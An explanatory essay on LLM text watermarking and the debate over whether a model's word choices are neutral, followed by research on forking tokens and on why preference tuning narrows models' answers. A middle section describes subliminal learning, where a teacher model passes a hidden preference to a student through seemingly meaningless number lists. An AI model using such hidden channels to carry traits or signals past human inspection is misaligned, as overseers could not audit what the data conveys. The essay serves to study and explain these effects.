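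In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers by Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Sander's team ran a similar comparison for *TextSeal* with 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, written by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Three annotators judged each pair, and 79% of the pairs were ties. The marked answer won 643 times and the unmarked answer 620 times. A further test ruled out an overall difference of more than five points in either direction, although for Arabic alone the test narrowly missed significance.

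This evidence did not convince everyone. A comment under Aaronson's post quotes John Gruber as saying it is "highly unlikely" that a choice of words can carry a detectable signal without affecting meaning. Gruber would expect the companies to show examples if it were possible. Aaronson replies that Gruber doesn't understand how models sample. He argues that a watermarked document can't be a damaged version of the original because the original "was only ever a cloud of probabilities". Mowshowitz treats Google's experiment as proof that the watermark does no harm in practice.

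Aaronson has the stronger case on single answers. The watermark is detected by checking the words against the key, and the unmarked model could have produced any particular marked text too. Comparing examples wouldn't settle the matter, because two answers to the same prompt usually differ even without a watermark. But defenders tend to overlook the limits of comparing user ratings. Users can rate an answer highly without noticing a wrong date in it, and only some users rate answers at all. Most importantly, each rating applies to one answer, so the ratings can't show whether answers to the same question became more alike.

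Anthropic cites both of Google's studies and says that its own internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. In its August explanation, Anthropic gives no figures for these tests and doesn't say how it measured creativity or whether anyone compared several answers to the same prompt. It calls Claude's watermark "a version of" SynthID-Text but doesn't specify the number of rounds, the exact number of preceding words, whether the software stores phrases from earlier answers, or how often the key changes. Outsiders would need those details to calculate how much more alike Claude's answers have become, though they could also measure it by sending the same prompt many times to the same model with the watermark on and off.

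## When a seemingly free word choice carries meaning

A random draw determines which word the reader gets, with or without a watermark. How much that matters depends on how different the candidate words are to the people who will use the text, and we can't learn that from the probabilities alone.

A choice between tokens is neutral if it makes no difference to anything the reader or a later user of the text cares about. People care about different things, so a choice can be neutral in one respect and matter in another. The table gives an invented example of each kind of difference.

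| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Truth | "The train leaves at 9:15" or "at 9:50" |
| Tone and register | "He died" or "He kicked the bucket" |
| What the words suggest about the writer | "lift" or "elevator" |
| The course of the text that follows | "I took the job, and" or "I took the job, but" |
| Patterns across many texts | "quietly" or "softly", settled the same way in a thousand stories |

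Replacing "and" with "but" doesn't change the factual claim about the job, but the sentence will then probably go on to express a regret. Someone looking up a train time needs only the right time, while a novelist may care about everything in the table.

Patterns across texts are easy to overlook because no single text contains them. Anthropic mentions that AI models use "quietly" much more often than one might expect. One "quietly" does no harm, but habits like this help detection software recognize AI writing. A watermark works in a similar way, through word choices that have to look neutral to a reader but together give a detector enough evidence to identify the text.

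### What each side claimed

Anthropic's example was "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". It called such choices low-stakes because the meaning is largely the same either way. Gruber replied that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that he wants the most precise word every time. In 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*, Jason Koebler agreed and quoted the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis: "Anthropic declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless." Aaronson and Mowshowitz answered that the words were random before anyone added a watermark.

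Gruber's conclusion that the watermark must make text worse needs three premises: two words always differ in how well they fit, the model's top-ranked word is the best one, and the watermark makes the model pick that word less often.

The green-list watermark that Gruber describes changes how often a model chooses each word, but Claude's kind of watermark does not. Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, gives the example of a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%. That model writes "grey" 20% of the time with or without Claude's kind of watermark.

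The premise about the top-ranked word is also wrong, and Gruber partly concedes this. In his follow-up on Daring Fireball, he accepts that models write better at a temperature of 1 than at 0, where they would always take the top word. He then argues that ordinary randomness is meant to improve the prose, while a watermark's randomness serves another purpose and so must do at least slight harm. But the purpose of a random number doesn't affect which word it selects.

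The remaining premise, that words differ, still holds. Say an editor would rate a sentence 9 with "overcast" and 6 with "grey". If the model picks "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%, the average rating is 8.4 with or without the watermark, so the watermark doesn't lower the average quality. But everyone who gets "grey" still gets the weaker sentence, because choosing between two words at random doesn't make them equally good.

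In Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing*, Daniel Jalkut defends watermarking by arguing that the model rates all the candidates as acceptable, so favoring one of them is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. He is right about the average effect, but a word isn't acceptable just because it could be drawn, since a model gives some probability to nearly every token, including bad ones. Mowshowitz complains about people who take "there are two possible continuations" to mean that both say the same thing. His own argument doesn't need the two to be equivalent, but Anthropic did say that their meanings were largely the same, which is what Koebler and Jarvis were objecting to.

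Moren, in *LLMs aren't writing*, doubts that there is a right word for a model to miss. In his view, a model's choice between "leaped" and "jumped" reveals nothing about the writer because there is no writer. Koebler says that a word he uses might come from his third-grade teacher or an inside joke, and admits that his real objection is to AI text in general. Gruber replies that he reads chatbot answers every day and cares about their tone, whatever produced them. Moren and Gruber can both be right, since a word can set the tone without revealing anything about a writer. But if a person signs the text, readers will take its words as evidence about that person.

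### Do perfect synonyms exist?

Gruber's claim about synonyms has support in linguistics. Dwight Bolinger argued in *Meaning and Form* (1977) that languages tend to keep one form for one meaning, so two ways of saying something normally differ in some way. In the 1980s Eve Clark, who studies how children learn words, proposed that any two forms differ in meaning, which she called the principle of contrast. A child who knows "dog" and hears "spaniel" would then look for a difference between them instead of treating the words as synonyms.

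Critics object that such a principle is hard to refute if every difference in dialect or register counts as a difference in meaning. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same animal, but a defender of contrast can still point out that one word is more common in some regions. Virginia Gathercole argued in 1989 that children's behavior could be explained without the principle. Sociolinguists in the tradition of William Labov need to treat some expressions as having the same meaning, because they study who uses which one.

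Much of this disagreement is about what counts as meaning. If everything in the earlier table counts, perfect synonyms are very rare at best. But a watermark is harmless if the remaining differences don't matter to anyone who uses the text.

### Five hard cases

Gruber's own example is the choice between "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity." Kirk McElhearn, who translated French to English for many years, told him that both would become "Il a sauté sur l'occasion" in French, so a French reader would not see the difference. In English, few readers of a business report would care which one the writer used, but a novelist might find that only one suits a character. McElhearn also wonders whether the many near-synonyms in English leave more room for a watermark than other languages do.

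"Holy Ghost" and "Holy Spirit" refer to the same being. In a 1977 television interview that Daring Fireball quotes, the writer Jorge Luis Borges said the choice between them would make all the difference in a poem, because "ghost" is a dark Saxon word and "spirit" a light Latin one. A textbook on doctrine could use either term at first mention, but after that the choice is no longer free, because switching between the terms may lead a newcomer to think they mean different things. The same goes for technical terms and for names in a contract.

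Koebler found "respiratory failure" and "cessation of breathing" in a pair of sample answers from Google's watermark study. Respiratory failure means that the lungs can't keep the oxygen or carbon dioxide in the blood at safe levels, and a patient can have it while still breathing hard. Choosing one phrase over the other can therefore make a medical statement false. A reader without medical training might not notice, because the two look like a formal and a plain way to say the same thing.

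Moren points out that a computer has no favorite fruit, so when a chatbot names its own favorite, "banana" is no truer than "pineapple." But the words mean different things, and the choice affects what follows, such as a recipe. If the chatbot is writing a profile for someone who loves bananas and can't stand pineapple, giving "pineapple" as that person's favorite would be false.

Under his post, Aaronson gives `c=a+b` and `c=b+a` as an example of a free choice in computer code. The two are equivalent for whole numbers. But in many programming languages, a plus sign between two pieces of text joins them, so swapping the order would turn "sunflower" into "flowersun". The order can also matter if *a* and *b* stand for operations and one changes something the other uses. A commenter doubted that code offers many free choices, because models copy the conventions of the existing code and formatting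 software standardizes details such as spacing.

### An undecided model

The published SynthID-Text method works only with probabilities and doesn't check whether a different word would break code or make a statement false. Anthropic says the watermark "isn't applied" in such cases, which could give the impression that the software does check. The answer to "2 + 2 =" is safe because the model gives "4" nearly all the probability, and the title of Newton's *Principia* is safe because "Mathematica" is almost certain to come next. If the model gave two dates for an obscure battle similar probabilities, the watermarking key would determine which date appeared, just as it determines whether "grey" or "overcast" appears.

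| | The reader wouldn't mind either | The reader needs one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Model undecided | "grey" or "overcast" in a casual message | two dates for an obscure battle |
| Model nearly certain | always "Sure!" where "Of course!" would do | "4" after "2 + 2 =" |

A watermark can act in both cells of the top row, and the entropy of the next-token distribution doesn't distinguish them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that tries to. They had a model answer the same question ten times and sorted the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. The probability of a meaning *c* is the total probability of all the answers *s* that express it, and semantic entropy is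 the entropy of these totals:

$$P(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s), \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

Here are two invented questions, each with three possible answers:

| Question | 50% | 25% | 25% | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | It's Paris | France's capital is Paris | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| When did the bridge open? | In 1931 | In 1913 | In 1921 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

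The model's wording is equally uncertain in both cases, but its possible answers make different claims only in the bridge case. This difference makes semantic entropy useful for predicting errors. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and the entropy of the wordings scored 0.691. Even a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. When asked which protein a cancer drug targets, one model sometimes gave the correct "KRASG12C" and sometimes the incorrect "KRASG12D".

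The grouping still requires judgment about what the reader needs. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The paper prints three sampled answers, one with only the year and two with the full date. Their semantic entropy is 0.92 bits if the dates count as different answers and zero if they count as the same. The method treated them as different and wrongly flagged the answer as a probable error. The method also ignores tone. It would put "He died" and "He kicked the bucket" in the same group because each implies the other.

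A watermark could interfere with this test, which depends on fresh randomness for each answer. With the Gumbel method and a single key, all ten requests would return the same text, so the semantic entropy would be zero even if the model was guessing.

### Words that decide where a text goes

Some word choices look trivial but matter many words later. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such choices in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They had it answer a question step by step. Then, at each token in the answer, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. They call a token a forking token if replacing it leads to a very different mix of final answers.

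Some forks are easy to understand. When the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model wrote that the actress was Mia Sara. After that, it almost always answered "Mia Sara". In a problem about the cost of electricity, where the correct answer was $21, the fork was a punctuation mark. After "weekly consumption", the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by".

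The share of answers with at least one clear fork varied widely by task:

| Task | Answers with a fork |
|---|---|
| Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Mathematics problems with answer options | 30% |
| School mathematics problems | 27% |
| Write a story | 7% |
| Keep track of a coin | 0% |

Each story had to finish with one of two prescribed endings, and the test recorded only which one the model reached. Changes to plot, character or mood along the way didn't count, so the low figure for stories doesn't mean that word choices in fiction are mostly neutral.

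With only 30 continuations per alternative, chance variation can also look like a fork. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 200 continuations, and 1,000 for two of the questions, with two newer 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the fluctuation disappeared. The disagreement between repeated measurements roughly halved each time the number of continuations quadrupled, as expected if chance were the cause. The likely answers hardly changed over long stretches, but shifted abruptly at a few points. So in these multiple-choice tests, most tokens had little effect on the final answer and a few largely decided it.

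The few word choices that matter may be concentrated where the model is least certain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the open model Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while the top 20% were above 0.672. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 on the paper's scale, which uses natural logarithms. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "however", "because" and "suppose", while the lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

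Wang's team then trained models by rewarding correct answers, but let them learn only from the top 20% of tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did better, by 7.7 points on the 2024 contest and 11.0 on the 2025 one. Training on only the other 80% made performance drop sharply. Lowering the temperature only at the undecided tokens also hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others.

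The team selected these tokens by entropy and did not test each one's effect on the answer, so some may be free choices, such as "thus" or "so". Even so, the result suggests that a watermark can affect more than incidental vocabulary. A watermark has the most influence where entropy is high, and in mathematical reasoning the argument can change direction at many of those points. A service that keeps one key may therefore push many users toward the same line of argument as well as the same vocabulary.

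### Number lists that pass on a preference

A choice can be neutral to every human reader and still matter to a later user of the text if that user is a model in training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
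2. They have it continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, one student answered "cat" 87% of the time.

The lists seem to have no meaning that a person could find. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, recount that Cloud's team could not identify the animal from the data, even with another language model as judge. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, although their order would mean nothing to a reader. Hadley and Gultepe suspect that the instruction changes the odds of certain numbers through accidental connections in the model's weights,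 which the student shares, rather than through meaningful ones, such as the link between cats and nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to the weights before making the teacher and student. The noise should have weakened any meaningful connections, but the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

The signal is concentrated in a small share of the tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) compared pairs of teachers, such as one that preferred ravens and one that preferred snails. Students trained on only the 12% of tokens where the teachers' distributions diverged picked up 1.17 times the usual amount of the preference, while students trained without those tokens picked up 0.14 times the usual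 amount.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the effect almost vanished. This may also be why the teacher and student normally have to start from the same model, since different models represent the same concept in different ways. Feng's team did find transfer between different models, but it was weak.

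These experiments don't show that a watermark passes on a preference. The instruction changed which numbers the teacher was likely to write, whereas a watermark that replaces the randomness in sampling leaves the average probabilities unchanged. The effect also doesn't depend on a random draw, since Nief, Fu and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026).

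Nief's team considers the effect fragile. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation began with the same general instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9%. The effect was strongest at a medium setting of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and it disappeared when the team trained all the weights. The team found no effect in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe got some of their strongest results with that model.

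Feng and colleagues reject the conclusion that LoRA causes the effect. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for add-ons of every size. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. Training all the weights also transferred it with 500,000 lists, but with 25,800 the student answered "cat" only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest add-on. Whether the choice of numbers was neutral therefore depended on how someone later trained a model on them, and Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of model-written data consider its intended use.

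## Why preference tuning favours a few answers

A randomness-replacing watermark keeps both "grey" and "overcast" in use, at the odds the model gave them. Preference tuning changes those odds. It can leave a model that writes one of the two words almost every time, even if the people who judged its answers were nearly evenly split. The tuning usually takes three steps:

1. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
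2. The developer fits a score to their choices, called the reward, which estimates how much people like an answer.
3. The model writes new answers, and training adjusts its weights to raise their average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this step.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

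$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

For the third step, let π be the tuned model's distribution over whole answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets how much it counts. Developers need some penalty because, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, maximizing the reward alone unavoidably makes the distribution collapse. With the penalty, the best possible distribution is

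$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is constant and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where π equals π*. The formula resembles the softmax, with β acting as a temperature on the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward and trains on the pairs of answers directly, but it has the same optimum.

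### From 60% to 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer wording A to wording B, and the reference model writes each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the tuned model's odds in favor of A are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or 57.7 to 1, and it writes A 98.3% of the time.

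| Raters who prefer A | Model writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, with two possible answers, if a share *p* of raters prefers answer *y*, the tuned model's probability for *y* is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The reference model's own tendencies have little effect by comparison. If 60% of raters prefer A, tuning at β = 0.1 makes a model that wrote B nine times in ten write A 86.5% of the time.

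They apply this to synonyms. If people hardly care which of two words a sentence contains, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a nearly even split, but the optimally tuned model would still use one of the words nearly all the time. An exact tie would keep both words in use, but chance easily breaks a tie. If 100 indifferent raters each picked a word at random, they could easily split 55 to 45, and tuning with β = 0.1 would turn that into 88 to 12. Real reward models fit one score to many different pairs instead of counting votes on each, so their errors may not resemble those of random votes, but small accidental gaps are still hard to avoid.

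Favouring the majority answer more strongly than raters do is an improvement for someone who asks only once. If the model always writes A, it matches a random rater's preference 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it copies the raters' 60–40 split. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this may be error. In that case, amplifying the majority preference helps cancel out mistakes, but it works badly when the minority had reasons for wanting something different.

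### A target that is already narrow

A model that always gives the same answer may have learned exactly what its training called for. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the model that best meets the training objective often gives only a few answers, so even perfect training with unlimited computation would produce such a model.

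This can happen in two ways. If rewards differ slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. GX-Chen's team gives the example of a reward gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001, a setting of β they describe as common. The higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that had the same probability in the reference model. If rewards are equal, the exponential terms cancel and the answers keep the odds they had in the reference model, whatever β is. Equal rewards are usual when a program awards 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one. If all four fruits earned the same reward, papaya would stay at one thirteenth of mango's probability however long the training ran.

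When answers differ in both their reward and their probability under the reference model, which one the tuned model favours depends on β. In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers had rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, but the reference model produced the higher-reward answer only about a seventh as often as the other. The two would have been equally likely after tuning at β ≈ 0.132. The lower-reward answer dominated when β was above that value, and the higher-reward answer dominated when it was below.

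*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It presents a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.01, wording B, which 40% of raters preferred, would keep a probability of about one in 400 quadrillion.

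Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, which seems odd when removing it makes the collapse worse. Their point is that it does two jobs with one setting:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first part is the tuned model's entropy, which favors variety. The second favors answers that were already likely in the reference model. The remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate weights. With λ for the weight on entropy and β for the weight on the second part, the optimum becomes

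$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Ordinary tuning sets λ equal to β. In the example where the reference model gives both answers equal probability, λ = 1 would preserve the 60–40 split, and λ = 0.2 would give 88–12. Raising λ amounts to raising the temperature over whole answers instead of separate tokens, so the answers keep the same order from most to least likely.

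Slocum's team had versions of Mistral 7B write stories about a doctor and a close relative. Both stories they print from the ordinary DPO model are about a Dr. Amelia. When the token temperature was raised to 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of computer code. With λ at twice β, the doctors were called Alanna and Emma Hughes and the text stayed readable, although one story shifted to an estranged brother it had never introduced. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it also beat DPO with top-k, top-p and min-p. However, quality fell as λ rose, and the best settings were well short of proportional representation. Ordinary DPO remained the best choice for easy and medium mathematics problems.

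GX-Chen's team changes the reward instead. Their method, MARA, selects the answers above a quality threshold and gives the rarer ones just enough extra reward to make them all equally likely at the optimum. At β = 0.1, papaya would need a bonus of 0.1 × ln 13, or about 0.26, to become as likely as mango. In a test, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave 3.9 to 4.0 different answers per prompt after ordinary training, and 4.1 and 4.6 after training with two versions of MARA. The margins of error were about ±0.25, and an embedding-based measure of diversity showed no gain over ordinary training. MARA's answers scored higher for quality on a second reward model that wasn't used in training.

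### Popular answers pull ahead

The formula for π* describes where training should end, but not how it gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem on the way. Training raises the expected reward, in which each answer's reward counts in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so common answers have a larger influence on each update. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer *i* and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average, then under idealized training

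$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose mango and banana are correct answers worth 1, and coconut and papaya are wrong answers worth 0. The average reward is 0.85, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.15. Each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.65 × 0.15, or 0.098, for mango and 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.030, for banana. Mango's lead therefore grows even though both answers earn the same reward, and the bigger the lead, the faster it grows.

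Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. "Inevitable" seems too strong once the penalty is part of the objective, because mango and banana then have definite probabilities at the optimum, in the same 13-to-4 ratio as before. The pressure towards collapse also weakens as the wrong answers disappear, since no answer has an advantage when all earn the same reward. But a small β pulls the probabilities back only weakly, and training may stop long before they return to that ratio.

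Their clearest experiment uses a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reached by 35 paths and the other by seven. The researchers trained a program on it with GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all 42 paths had stayed equally likely, the program would have gone to the first destination 83% of the time. It found both destinations early in training but eventually went to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping choices random.

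The remedy divides each answer's reward by its frequency in the group. In a group of 16 with 12 mangoes and 4 bananas, a correct mango would earn 1.33 and a correct banana 4. On three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions, this raised the share of solutions that a language model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. At equilibrium, an answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This is ideal when every answer is either right or wrong, but with quality scores, an answer rated 4 appears half as often as one rated 8, which is more bad writing than most users would accept. Counting frequencies also requires answers that repeat, and no two essays are identical.

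Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, avoid the second problem with a classifier like the one in *NoveltyBench*. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it. If a model writes four jokes about programming and two of them use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the three others, so it keeps two thirds of its score. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

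The table compares DARLING with GRPO using a reward for quality alone, both starting from two Llama models that their developer had already tuned. It gives the number of different answers per prompt on *NoveltyBench* and the win rate, judged by GPT-4o, against a standard set of answers.

| | Different answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B | Different answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
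| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

When asked for the first website to check for a leather wallet, the 70B model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, with different reasons. Li's team attributes the higher win rates to exploration, since a model that keeps trying different answers during training finds more good ones.

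*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reported less favorable results after rerunning DARLING on Qwen3-8B and testing the model on seven benchmarks of general ability. With one set of training prompts, average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.9%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 63.5%. With prompts like those in the original study, the average hardly changed, but mathematics accuracy still fell to 77.9%. Evidently, a model can lose other skills even when a judge prefers its answers.

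The same paper proposes mode-conditioned training, in which one model learns to answer as six numbered roles. The instruction gives only the role's number, as in "You are role 3." For each prompt, the model answers once in every role, and each answer receives a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five. An answer can receive the bonus only if its quality is above a threshold based on how well the original model scored on the same prompt. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching languages. Without the threshold and the quality reward, accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles.

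The title refers to a test in which 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, against 18 from the original model. Over four open-ended tasks, the average distance between answers, measured by embeddings, rose from 0.164 to 0.419. Average accuracy on the general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but about five sixths of that gain came from two tests where the original model had done unusually badly. When the model reasoned before answering, variety on *NoveltyBench* tripled, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The printed examples suggest how that could happen. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles produced six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night", and Michael Connelly's thriller *The Night Fire* is a weaker answer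 than Harper Lee's novel.

Without a role number, the model answers in its standard way. The developers see this as an advantage, because a factual question such as Einstein's birthday should get only one answer. But when many people each ask once, the method adds no variety to their answers unless the service assigns them different roles.

### A taste for familiar text

The grid experiment had no human raters. When people do the judging, their taste may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer text that feels familiar, as decades of psychology would suggest, and that rewards therefore favor typical answers over equally good unusual ones. They model the reward as

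$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the bias. (They add a noise term that doesn't affect the result.) Among answers of equal usefulness, the optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution just as a temperature below 1 would.

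To estimate α, Zhang's team took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether raters gave the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more predictable to a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has had no tuning. They did so more often than chance, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With α = 0.57, raters would prefer a word that is twice as likely as its synonym about 60% of the time, so familiarity alone could produce the 60–40 split in the earlier example. With the same α and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and mango's share among the four fruits would rise from 65% to 99.96%.

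That calculation works for one-word answers, because the team estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers were 200 tokens long, α would have to be divided by 200, and γ at β = 0.1 would be only about 1.03. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the bias exists than that it has a large effect on long texts. The more predictable of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer, and so more useful.

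In four other collections of preferences, the favored answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and in one collection GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that training after the base stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is a further reason to doubt that models simply learn the raters' taste, since one might expect that to affect both their writing and their judgments.

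As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the prompt to ask for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list with plausible weights. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states in this way, its stated probabilities came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. Direct requests kept returning states like California and Texas.

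For poems, stories and jokes, this prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. The team sampled 30 answers from separate requests for five, so the figure also reflects differences between lists. Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Direct request | List of five | List with probabilities |
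|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, though they don't have to be accurate for the method to work.

Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered writing quality, mostly in smaller models. More elaborate versions avoided this loss in larger models and sometimes improved quality. Writing five answers also takes longer and costs more than writing one. The method is the most practical of these remedies because users can apply it to any chatbot without access to its settings. Its success is little evidence that raters' taste caused the collapse, because it should work whatever the cause, as long as the model can still produce the other answers.

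### Telling the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions, most clearly about two answers that are equally good:

| Explanation | What happens to two equally good answers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | With equal rewards, they keep the odds they had in the reference model | A different objective, even if training is otherwise the same |
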